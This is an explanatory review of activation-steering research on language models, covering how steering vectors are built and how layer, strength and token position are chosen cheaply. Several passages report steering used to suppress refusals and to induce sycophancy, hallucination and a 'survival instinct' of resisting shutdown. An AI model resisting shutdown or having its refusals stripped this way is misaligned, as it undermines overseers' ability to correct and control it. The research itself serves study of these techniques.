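# Choosing the layer, strength and position of inference-time interventions without full rollouts

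## What has to be tuned, and why is it expensive?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to suppress or induce refusals, and to bring out traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). Steering takes little compute to apply and is easy to undo, but the same vector may do nothing at one layer, work well a few layers later, and produce nonsense at twice the strength. Finding a setting that works usually means generating and grading a lot of text.

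### From contrastive pairs to a steering vector

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, maintains a vector called the residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model first turns the token into a long vector. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, and the model decodes the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Anything a researcher adds to the stream partway through the model therefore reaches every later layer.

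To find a direction that stands for a concept, researchers use contrastive pairs: two inputs or responses that differ in whether they show the concept. One question used by Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, offers a dollar for a correct quiz answer now or two dollars for one in a week. The model runs over the question twice, once with the impatient answer attached and once with the patient one, and the researchers store the residual stream each time. Call the two stored vectors a⁺ and a⁻. With N such pairs, the average difference is the steering vector, which the field calls a difference-in-means vector:

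v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Averaging over many pairs cancels most of what is peculiar to any single question. During generation, the intervention replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer with a shifted version:

h ← h + α·v

α is the strength. At α = 1, the addition moves an activation from the average of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. At α = 2, it moves the activation twice as far, and a negative α moves it away from the concept.

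That reading of α holds only if v keeps its natural length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales its vector to length one before multiplying it by α. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found that on two of their three models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed roughly 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors for a comparable effect. Strengths reported in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

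### Layer, strength and position

The choice of layer usually determines both where to intervene and which vector to use, because each layer has its own residual stream values and so its own difference-in-means vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that activations for opposite behaviours begin to separate about a third of the way up the Llama 2 models. A vector taken below that point carries little of the concept, while a change made near the top has few layers left to act on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* takes its vector at layer 40, which leaves half the network to run after the intervention.

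The best steering strength depends on the layer. When van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 towards short-sighted choices in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, the best strength was 10 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 15. A search therefore has to try combinations of layer and strength, which multiplies the number of settings.

Position is the easiest choice to confuse, because the word covers both where researchers extract the vector and where they add it. Panickssery and colleagues extract theirs at the answer-letter token, then add it at every position after the user's prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* extracts at the moment generation begins and adds at every token position. For free-text responses, where no single token holds the answer, Hundia and colleagues compare three places to extract: the average over all response tokens, the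 last response token, and the last prompt token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adding the vector to all tokens, including the prompt, from adding it only to generated tokens. Combining the three places to extract with the two ways to add gives six versions of every layer-and-strength pair. Many searches avoid these extra combinations by fixing the positions in advance.

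### What full evaluation involves

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a full evaluation of rank-1 steering (steering with a single vector) in enough detail to estimate how much compute it takes. For each setting, the steered model answers 100 questions that were not used to build the vector. Each answer is one rollout, a complete response of up to 256 tokens, with the vector added at every generated token. A second language model, Gemma 3 12B, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly the concept appears and again for coherence. Coherence means whether the answer makes sense as a reply to the question, so a false answer can still score 100. The utility of a setting is the mean of the two scores, averaged over the 100 questions. The team also tried a relevance score but dropped it because it fell whenever coherence fell and required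 an extra call to the judge.

The table shows an invented case. The concept is nautical language, the prompt asks how to keep bread fresh, and only the strength changes.

| Strength | Response | Concept | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the loaf in a paper bag and freeze what you will not eat in two days. | 0 | 98 | 49 |
| 3 | Stow the loaf in a paper bag, well clear of the damp, and freeze what the crew will not eat in two days. | 85 | 94 | 89.5 |
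| 6 | Stow the tide the loaf the harbour the tide tide the sea the tide | 90 | 8 | 49 |

At strength 1, the steering is too weak, and the model gives a good answer that lacks the concept. At strength 3, the answer is good and includes the concept. At strength 6, the steering is too strong, and the output is no longer a usable response. Fan and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in steering success across 1.4 million steered responses.

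Both failures in the example have a utility of 49, so the average doesn't show whether the model ignored the vector or the vector broke the model. A record of the search should therefore keep the two scores separate. Other teams combine the scores differently. Herbster and colleagues take the highest trait score among settings that keep at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved baseline. Hundia and colleagues keep a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 responses pass a fluency check, partly because a judge can mistake gibberish for the target behaviour, such as hallucination. Li and colleagues had earlier multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, which stops a model from scoring well by declining to comment on everything. Multiplying the example's invented scores and dividing by 100 gives 0, 79.9 and 7.2, which separates the settings much more sharply than the mean does.

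### Grid searches by hand, 2023 to 2024

The first steering papers chose their settings from hand-made grids, and the practice persists. Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, so they had to choose the number of heads as well as the strength of the shift. They had no theoretical argument for the best values, so they ran a standard sweep and advised users to set the strength by trial and error.

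Alexander Turner and colleagues, also in 2023, built each vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The later version of their paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), describes the tuning as "simple grid search", usually over strengths from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24, with the position fixed. Panickssery and colleagues swept every layer of Llama 2 at strengths of −1 and 1. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. For free-form answers, they tried larger strengths, saw text quality drop, and narrowed the range by hand.

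Van der Weij and colleagues searched a wider grid of 14 strengths, from 0.5 to 300, at eight layers. They tested these 112 settings for each of five behaviours and in both directions. They rejected a setting as broken, however good its score, if more than 5% of the outputs were not valid answers or if the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions made grids of this size practical because the model answers with a single token, which the experimenter can check against a key without a judge. But users mostly want free text, and Hundia and colleagues caution that findings from single-token tests do not necessarily transfer to it. Testing open-ended generation requires the model to write a full response and a judge to read it.

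### The cost of a sweep

Robertson and colleagues report their timings. On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, Gemma 3 27B took about 4 minutes to generate 100 steered responses, and judging them took about 30 seconds. One setting therefore costs 4.5 minutes. The model has 62 layers, and the team searched nine strengths between 0.5 and 4.5:

62 layers × 9 strengths = 558 settings

558 × 4.5 minutes = 2,511 minutes, or about 42 hours

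Those 42 hours cover one concept, one way of building the vector and one choice of positions. (Robertson and colleagues count 63 layers, apparently including the initial embedding, and the extra layer would add about 40 minutes.) Comparing two sets of positions doubles the time to 84 hours. Repeating the basic sweep for all 20 concepts in their study would take 35 days on the same machine. Llama 3.3 70B is slower, at 5 minutes of generation per setting on two H100s, so sweeping its 80 layers at nine strengths takes 66 hours per concept.

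Instead of running such a sweep, the team limited each search to 50 trials and used Bayesian optimization to pick each new setting based on the results so far. Fifty trials take 225 minutes, just under 4 hours, and cover 9% of the grid. Faster hardware would shorten the full sweep and the 50-trial search by the same factor. Even with limited trials and a cache that reused earlier results, the whole project took an estimated 4,000 GPU-hours.

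Longer responses increase the compute needed for tuning. For two of its larger models, *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses three samples per prompt and a limit of 4,096 tokens, sixteen times the limit in the calculation above. The steering sweeps for those models cover only two layers each (layers 20 and 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, and 32 and 50 of 64 in QwQ-32B), probably because of the compute required. With so few layers tried, a poor result could mean either that steering does not work on the behaviour or that it works only at layers that were not tested.

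### Cheaper measurements, in order of cost

A proxy is a measurement that researchers use to predict the result of a full evaluation with less work. The table compares the extra work for one setting on 100 prompts, assuming the 256-token limit used by Robertson and colleagues. The figures of six tokens and ten prompts are illustrative.

| Measurement | Model's extra work | Judge scores |
|---|---|---|
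| Stored activations only | None | 0 |
| One forward pass per prompt | 100 passes, no text generated | 0 |
| First six tokens | 600 tokens, plus 100 unsteered passes | 0 |
| Rollouts on ten prompts | Up to 2,560 tokens | 20 |
| Full evaluation | Up to 25,600 tokens | 200 |

The activations stored while building the vector can be reused to measure how far apart the positive and negative examples lie at each layer, without running the model again. Hundia and colleagues use a score of this kind to pick one or three layers out of 22. With five strengths to try at each layer, that means 5 or 15 steered runs per behaviour, compared with 110 for the full sweep. Building the vector can still take a lot of compute, though. Panickssery and colleagues built a multiple-choice vector in less than five minutes on one GPU, but the free-text recipe of Robertson and colleagues requires 1,000 unsteered responses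 per concept, as many as ten settings of a sweep. Because the score is computed without steering, it ranks layers but doesn't indicate how strongly to steer.

A forward pass is one run of the network over a text, ending in probabilities for the next token. In a single unsteered pass, a researcher can examine every layer by reading its residual stream through the model's output layer, a technique called the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the accuracy of these readings with the effect of steering at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. A steered pass also tests the strength of the intervention, but it covers only one setting. Li and colleagues used steered passes on ordinary web text to measure how far the intervention moved next-token probabilities, as a gauge of unwanted disturbance.

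Generating a few tokens lets the vector's effect build up over several steps. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write the start of its response, run the unsteered model over the same words, and compare the two models' internal states. They measure the work in generated tokens, which in a full rollout also approximates how much text the judge has to read. By this measure, generating six tokens per prompt takes a little over 2% of the work of a full evaluation.

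Rollouts on a handful of prompts produce actual responses to grade, but the average grade is noisy. Its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, the standard error is 3 points with 100 prompts and about 9.5 with ten. Ten prompts are therefore enough to detect a setting that produces gibberish, but seldom enough to distinguish two good settings that differ by five points.

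Measurements that take less compute also capture less of what the user cares about. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tests theoretical predictions about the effects of increasing strength across several models, concepts and layers. The predictions for next-token probabilities held overall, with the main exceptions at early layers. The paper describes its prediction for the probability that the concept appears in generated text as "more often true than false", and the curves were less regular for harder concepts such as lying than for easier ones such as joy.

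## Can the layer be chosen from activations that are already stored?

Building a difference-in-means vector leaves stored activations from every layer, half from examples that show the concept and half from examples that don't. The two groups are well separated at some layers and overlap at others. The simplest selection rule is to steer at the layer where they are most separated. In the most direct test so far, this rule reduced the search from 110 steered runs to 15, usually with little loss in performance, but its reliability depended on which tokens the activations came from.

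### The discriminability index

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured the separation one layer at a time, using the discriminability index (d′).

Let μ⁺ be the mean of the positive activations, μ⁻ the mean of the negative ones, and μ the point halfway between them. The steering vector v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ runs along the straight line through the two means. Each stored activation a has a position on that line:

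κ(a) = 2 · (a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

The dot product measures only how far a lies from μ along v. The factor of 2 and the division by the squared length of v set the scale. At the positive mean, a − μ is half of v, so κ = 2 × ½‖v‖² / ‖v‖² = 1. At the negative mean, κ = −1. All layers therefore share one scale, however large their activations are.

The gap between the means is now always 2, and layers differ only in how widely the individual examples scatter around them. Let s be the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. Then:

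d′ = 2 / s

Raising s from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers d′ from 4 to 2. If each group is normally distributed, this increases the share of activations on the wrong side of the midpoint from about 2% to about 16%.

None of this requires another run of the model, because the activations that the formula projects onto v are the ones v was computed from. With 300 contrastive pairs and 22 layers, it takes 13,200 dot products, which is less arithmetic than a model with 8 billion parameters does to process a single token.

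Because the same examples are used to define the line and to measure the separation along it, d′ somewhat overstates how well the vector would separate new examples, and more so when there are few pairs. This distorts the value of d′ more than the ranking of layers, since every layer uses the same pairs.

### Which behaviours steer well

Braun and colleagues first used d′ to predict which behaviours respond to steering at all. For each of 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's personality and attitudes, they built a vector from 250 examples, added it to Llama 2 7B at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured success by the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Question sets with a higher d′ showed larger average effects.

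A related predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ of the individual pairs. It is close to 1 when the differences all point the same way and close to 0 when their directions are scattered. The two predictors were correlated, and steering tended to be stronger when either was higher.

Both also predicted how often steering backfired. For about a third of all test questions, adding the vector lowered the logit of the desired answer relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. At 50%, the vector pushes as many questions the wrong way as the right way, and the average can still look positive if the helpful pushes are larger. (A push in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the answer, because the measure counts any fall in the gap.)

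Rewriting the training prompts did little to fix weak datasets. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats and found that the resulting vectors performed about equally well on the same dataset, even though they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. This fits the finding in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the weak cases to the method itself, arguing that a single straight direction is too simple to capture how the model represents many behaviours.

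A low d′ at every layer is therefore a reason to doubt the vector before running a sweep. But Braun and colleagues compared datasets with the layer held fixed, and a measure could compare datasets well without being able to rank the layers for a single dataset.

### From comparing datasets to comparing layers

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, provide some of the missing evidence. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 multiple-choice datasets, and treated every combination of dataset and layer as a separate observation. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

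SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positives + total variance of the negatives)

The ratio resembles d′, but its denominator counts scatter in every direction, not only along the steering line. Steerability here is the slope of the logit gap against steering strength, α. The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the six models.

Some of that correlation comes from differences between datasets, which don't help anyone choose a layer. After Bhattarai and Alhanai removed those differences statistically, the correlation across all models was still 0.74. The corresponding rank correlation, which considers only the order of the observations, was 0.56, and it ranged by model from 0.43 for Qwen3 14B to 0.70 for Llama 3.2 3B. The rank correlation is more relevant because choosing a layer means ranking the candidates. A rank correlation of 0.56 is enough to discard the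 poor layers, but the top-ranked layer will often not be the best.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the persona datasets, the length of the vector alone had almost no linear correlation with steerability (−0.03), while the full ratio, which divides by the scatter, had a correlation of 0.70. A layer where the two means are far apart is therefore not necessarily a good place to steer.

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. Across 6,000 simulated datasets, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-in-means vector matched that direction. Good separation therefore suggests that the vector is close to the true direction. The ratio doesn't measure whether a change in that direction will affect later layers, which may be why it correlates less strongly with actual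 steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai agree that separation is informative about layers as well as datasets, but their evidence is correlational. They did not use the score to pick layers and compare the results with a full sweep. They also did not evaluate free text or fluency.

### LayerNavigator and steering at several layers

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, built a selection rule from the same two ideas, separation and directional agreement. For each layer, their score is a sum:

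S = D + C

C, for consistency, is directional agreement. D, for discriminability, is the fraction of all scatter along the steering direction that comes from the gap between the two groups. On the κ scale, the gap contributes 1 and the scatter within the groups contributes s², where s is the standard deviation within the groups, so D = 1 / (1 + s²). For example, D is 0.8 when s is 0.5, and 0.5 when s is 1.0.

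Ranking layers by D alone gives the same order as ranking them by d′, provided both use the same activations, because D falls whenever s rises. Adding C can change that order. Suppose layer 12 has a d′ of 4 and a consistency of 0.3, while layer 15 has a d′ of 3 and a consistency of 0.5. The scores, D + C, are 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 for layer 12 and 0.69 + 0.50 = 1.19 for layer 15, so LayerNavigator ranks layer 15 higher despite its lower d′. Consistency affects the ranking most when separation is already good, since D rises only from 0.90 to 0.96 as d′ goes from 6 to 10.

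Sun and colleagues designed the score mainly for steering at several layers at once, where a sweep soon becomes impractical. A model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three, even at a single strength. LayerNavigator scores each layer once and selects as many of the highest-scoring layers as the user wants. Sun and colleagues report better alignment than with existing selection strategies, with no additional data and negligible overhead.

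A later paper, *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results for LayerNavigator. It compares LayerNavigator with its own score, which uses a different geometric idea and often favours different layers. The researchers steered five models on six persona tasks at a fixed strength of 1 and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched the persona. The table gives these averages as percentages for LayerNavigator and two simpler rules.

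| Model | Unsteered | One random layer | One layer by D alone | LayerNavigator, one layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

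When only one layer was steered, LayerNavigator beat a random choice on all five models, but by more than about one percentage point only on Llama 3B. Discriminability alone beat a random layer on just two of the five, and on Qwen2.5 3B the layers it chose made the model perform worse than no steering. The consistency term therefore seems to help, and relying on d′ alone is risky.

Extra layers helped the Llama models most. On Llama 3B, a second layer raised the figure from 73.8% to 81.4%, but a third brought it back down to 75.1%. Each added layer is another push of the same size, so the total may have become too strong. The scores also come from the unsteered model, so they don't reflect how an intervention at one layer changes the activations at all the layers above it. When Nguyen and colleagues extracted new activations after each added layer, the three-layer result improved from 85.0%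 to 86.3% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 81.8% to 82.9% on Qwen2.5 32B, but fell from 86.4% to 85.2% on Llama 8B.

The ranking can also depend on the wording of the examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) altered the training prompts with automated attacks designed to preserve meaning, and the layer ranked best by LayerNavigator could move by up to 17 positions.

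### Testing d′ against a full sweep

Hundia and colleagues chose layers by d′, steered at those layers, and checked the results against a complete grid, a comparison missing from the correlational work. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination (inventing facts instead of rejecting a false premise), myopic reward (taking a small reward now over a larger one later), survival instinct (resisting being switched off) and corrigibility (accepting correction).

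They began with multiple-choice questions, using 300 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The full sweep covered layers 10 to 31 at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Under the top-1 rule, they tried the five strengths only at the layer with the highest d′. Under the top-3 rule, they tried all five at each of the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the layer and strength with the best validation accuracy, so choosing the layer still required steered runs.

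Hundia and colleagues compared each rule with the full sweep by calculating a recovery share, which is the improvement over the unsteered model at the rule's chosen setting divided by the improvement at the sweep's best setting. For hallucination on Gemma, the unsteered model gave the target answer 32% of the time. The sweep's best setting raised this to 96%, and the top-1 layer raised it to 72%, so the recovery share was 40/64, or about 63%.

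Across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the median recovery share was 83% for top-1 and 97% for top-3. In five of the 15, however, the layer with the highest d′ recovered less than two-thirds of the available improvement. Three of those five involved hallucination, the behaviour on which d′ did worst for every model. In a fourth, sycophancy on Llama, steering at the recommended layers lowered the score from 86% to 82%, while the best setting reached 88%.

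The sycophancy case also shows how coarse the measurements are. With 50 test questions, the four-point fall is two answers and the possible two-point gain was one. Dividing the fall by the possible gain gives a recovery share of −200%, which means almost nothing. More generally, an accuracy of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of almost six points, larger than the median gap of four points between the top-1 layer and the best one. The sweep also picked the best of 110 settings using only 50 validation questions, so some of that setting's lead there is luck. The true optimum could be better than the one the sweep found, which would make the recovery shares too high.

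Choosing by d′ worked well here, even though discriminability alone hardly beat random layers in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Two differences in design probably explain part of this. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer, which can bring a mediocre layer closer to the best one, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept the strength at 1. Hundia and colleagues also left out layers 0 to 9, where earlier work had found weak effects. Their comparison has no random or fixed-layer baseline. On Llama and Qwen, nearly all the best layers for multiple choice fell between 11 and 18, so a practitioner who always tried three layers in that range might have done nearly as well. The recovery shares show that choosing by d′ is safe in most cases, but not how much d′ itself contributes to the result.

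Even so, the savings would be large. Trying only three layers would cut the 42-hour sweep of Gemma 3 27B to about two hours.

### Open-ended responses and the choice of token

For free text, Hundia and colleagues had to create new contrastive pairs. They gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told it to show the behaviour, recorded its response, then repeated the question with an instruction to do the opposite. For each behaviour, they used 128 pairs for training, 32 for validation and 32 for testing. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the steered responses and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

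The table compares the three places where they extract activations. The system prompt is still in context only at the last prompt token. The choice of place affects both the steering vector and d′, since they are computed from the same activations.

| Activations taken from | Highest d′ across layers | Median recovery, top-1 / top-3 | Mean score, top-1 / top-3 / full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All response tokens (mean-pooled) | 1.2–6.9 | 89% / 100% | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
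| Last prompt token (prompt-only) | 5.2–29.3 | 80% / 99% | 0.80 / 0.89 / 0.95 |
| Last response token (last-token) | 0.9–4.0 | 33% / 90% | 0.54 / 0.61 / 0.71 |

The d′ column gives the range across models and behaviours, and the last column gives the average of the 15 test scores that Hundia and colleagues report for each method.

The best source of activations depends partly on how many layers the user can test. With three layers to try, prompt-only vectors reach a mean score of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for mean-pooled vectors. With only one layer, their scores are nearly the same. Hundia and colleagues call mean-pooled vectors the most reliable for choosing layers, and these vectors do have the highest recovery shares. But a recovery share compares each method with its own best result, which is higher for prompt-only vectors than for mean-pooled ones.

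Prompt-only activations separate far more cleanly than the others, with d′ up to 29.3, but their top-1 layer is less dependable, so a high d′ is not a reason to prefer one source over another. Much of the separation probably arises because the model has just processed two opposite instructions. This can make activations differ sharply at many layers, including some where adding the vector has little effect on the answer. For hallucination on Llama, for example, the top-1 layer scored 0.44 and the best of the top three scored 0.60, while a setting in the full sweep scored 0.97.

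Last-token vectors are the weakest on every measure, and most of their failures are in Qwen. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, the Qwen layers with the highest d′ were between 24 and 30, but the best layers for steering were between 14 and 18. Testing three layers hardly helped because all three were too late. Corrigibility reached 0.60 when 0.93 was possible, and sycophancy reached 0.52 when 0.84 was possible. One plausible reason is that the model has already expressed the behaviour by the final token, and its late layers clearly record this. That record makes responses with and without the behaviour easy to separate, but changing it so near the output leaves the model little chance to write something different.

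Steering survival instinct with mean-pooled vectors failed on Llama and Qwen for different reasons. On Llama, the unsteered score was 0.23 and the best setting reached 0.76, but the top three layers reached only 0.50, so the ranking left out an effective layer. On Qwen, the unsteered score was 0.39 and the best setting in the sweep reached only 0.45, so no method of choosing layers could have helped. The problem was the vector, because when Hundia and colleagues took the activations from the last prompt token instead, the best Qwen setting reached 0.99 and the top three layers reached 0.82. If steering fails at all of the layers with the highest d′, rebuilding the vector from another token may therefore be a better use of compute than searching more layers.

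### What the fluency filter adds

All these open-ended results depend on the fluency check that Hundia and colleagues use to reject broken settings, and d′ cannot replace it. A response passes if the judge rates its fluency at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. In one example, they asked Gemma whether it would accept being changed to converse in the style of a particular book. With the vector added at layer 25 at a strength of 2, the answer was willing and fluent. At a strength of 10, the response repeated a question about what would make it "even better" over and over. The judge still gave this response +3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, but 0 for fluency.

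Both responses come from the same layer and so have the same d′. A search based only on the behaviour score could keep the broken setting, and the geometry would not reveal the problem. The exact number of passes required probably matters little, because most settings produced either very few garbled responses or mostly garbled ones, although Hundia and colleagues did not formally test other thresholds. Some layers had no usable strength, including eight for myopic reward on Llama with last-token vectors.

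### Why the same projection fails on single responses

If κ places the training examples on the correct side of the midpoint, it might also show whether steering worked on a particular response, which would save most of the judging. Hundia and colleagues tested this by steering at the top-1 layer, then running the unsteered model over the question and the steered output together. They computed κ from this second run and counted a positive value as a prediction that the output showed the behaviour. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and about 0 for guessing.

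For multiple-choice answers, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for myopic reward, hallucination and corrigibility, where the highest d′ was 5 or more. It was between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where the highest d′ was 2.5 or less. So if the steered behaviour is well separated, a practitioner can check single-token answers with the projection alone.

The method failed in open-ended generation. With mean-pooled vectors, every steered response showed the behaviour in eight of the 15 cases, so there were no responses without it for comparison. In the other seven, the coefficient ranged from −0.11 to 0.20, which is within the range of roughly ±0.36 that chance alone produces with about 30 responses. Several coefficients were exactly 0, probably because every response fell on the same side of the midpoint.

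Low separation explains part of this, since d′ is lower for mean-pooled activations than for multiple-choice ones. It can't explain the prompt-only results, where d′ was very high but the coefficients were still mostly near chance. They were low because the training activations come from just before the model starts to write, while the test activations come from the text it has written. A midpoint that separates the activations for two instructions may not separate those for two finished responses. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is one token, in the same position during training and testing.

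Choosing a layer by d′ requires only that layers with better separation tend to steer better on average, and errors on individual examples can cancel out. Judging a single response requires more, because the midpoint must be in the right place for text the model generated under steering, and the training data don't guarantee that. A user who has chosen the layer by d′ therefore still needs a judge to grade the responses.

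## Why do geometric scores pick different layers?

Both d′ and LayerNavigator treat variation between examples as noise, so they give a layer a lower score when its examples vary more. TopoSteer, by Nguyen and colleagues, gives such layers a higher score. The two approaches can rank the same layers in opposite orders, and on one task the layers they selected gave results 33 percentage points apart. On most models, though, the choice between them made little difference, and neither did much better than choosing layers at random.

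### How TopoSteer scores a layer

TopoSteer treats the displacements aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, whose average is the steering vector, as a cloud of points and measures how far the cloud extends. Before taking the differences, it standardizes the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean over all examples and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a few coordinates with large values would dominate the distances.

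The score is the total length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight connections that links all the points. You can build the tree by going through the pairs of points from closest to farthest, connecting a pair only if the two points aren't already linked, directly or through other points. Here is an invented example with four displacements in two dimensions: W = (2, −1), X = (3, −1), Y = (3, 1) and Z = (8, 1).

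| Pair | Distance | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| W–X | 1 | Yes |
| X–Y | 2 | Yes |
| W–Y | 2.24 | No, X already links them |
| Y–Z | 5 | Yes, and the tree is complete |
| X–Z | 5.39 | No |
| W–Z | 6.32 | No |

The tree's length is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. TopoSteer computes this length at every layer and steers at the layers with the longest trees. With 700 pairs, it computes 244,650 distances per layer but doesn't need to run the model again. Moving the whole cloud leaves every distance unchanged, so the average displacement has no direct effect on the score.

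Nguyen and colleagues also test a direction-only version, which rescales every displacement to length one before building the tree. A long tree then means that the displacements point in many different directions. This is nearly the opposite of LayerNavigator's consistency term, and it conflicts with Braun and colleagues' finding that datasets with better-aligned displacements steer better.

### The reversal theorem

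Suppose we double each point's distance from the average of the four, (4, 0). The steering vector stays the same, but the distances between the points double, so the tree's length rises from 8 to 16. LayerNavigator's score falls. If the two activations in each pair lie at plus and minus half the displacement, discriminability drops from 0.74 to 0.42 and consistency from 0.95 to 0.60.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal for discriminability. Hold the layer, the two class means and the standardization fixed, and multiply every example's deviation from its class mean by σ. Then:

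tree length = σ · L

D = 1 / (1 + σ²s²)

L is the tree's length at σ = 1, and s is the standard deviation on the κ scale, as before. Increasing σ always lengthens the tree and lowers discriminability.

The theorem covers only this artificial family of point clouds at a single layer. Real layers also differ in their class means and in the shape of their scatter, and the two methods sometimes choose the same layers. The theorem also doesn't show which score better predicts steering. One might even expect LayerNavigator's score to do better, because the more the displacements vary, the less well their average represents any one of them. The evidence for preferring longer trees therefore comes from the experiments.

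Variation that both members of a pair share can also make the rankings differ. If a question's topic shifts both activations by the same amount, the shift adds to the scatter that lowers discriminability but cancels out of the displacement.

The other is the standardization. The standard deviation of a coordinate includes the gap between the classes, so dividing by it shrinks the cloud more where the classes are far apart. If the separation is spread evenly over the coordinates, the tree's length is divided by √(1 + ρ), where ρ is the squared half-gap divided by the within-class variance. Raising ρ from 0 to 3 halves the score. TopoSteer can therefore rank a layer lower just because its classes are better separated. Nguyen and colleagues describe a standardization that avoids this, but leave testing it to future work.

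### Results on six persona tasks

The LayerNavigator figures in the previous section come from this same experiment, which uses six sets of yes/no questions about traits such as conscientiousness, religious observance and a wish to build alliances. For each trait, Nguyen and colleagues built the vectors from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 other questions. As before, the strength was always 1, and the score was the average probability of the matching answer.

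When all the chosen layers are steered at once, five models and three layer counts give 15 comparisons. The direction-only version beat LayerNavigator in ten, tied in one and lost in four. The standardized version, which the theorem describes, won seven, tied one and lost seven. These results give little reason to think that the theorem's quantity is a better guide than LayerNavigator's score.

The table shows how far each method was ahead of randomly chosen layers, in percentage points, averaged over the three layer counts.

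| Model | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, standardized | TopoSteer, direction-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +3.4 | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| Llama 8B | −1.4 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.4 | +2.4 | −0.2 | +13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| All five | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

LayerNavigator and the direction-only version each beat random layers in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the standardized version did so in 12. The margins were usually small, and the standardized version was within one point of random in ten comparisons. Most of the direction-only version's four-point average lead comes from Qwen2.5 3B. Without that model, its lead is 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the standardized version and 1.1 for LayerNavigator. Discriminability alone lost to random layers in ten of the 15 comparisons.

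The random baseline is a single layer drawn from the middle third of the model, a range that already excludes many poor layers. A single draw is also noisy. For alliance building on Llama 8B, the random layer scored 89.4%, compared with 81.7% for the single layer chosen by LayerNavigator and 83.0% for the one chosen by the standardized version. Several draws per task would have shown how much of each margin was due to chance.

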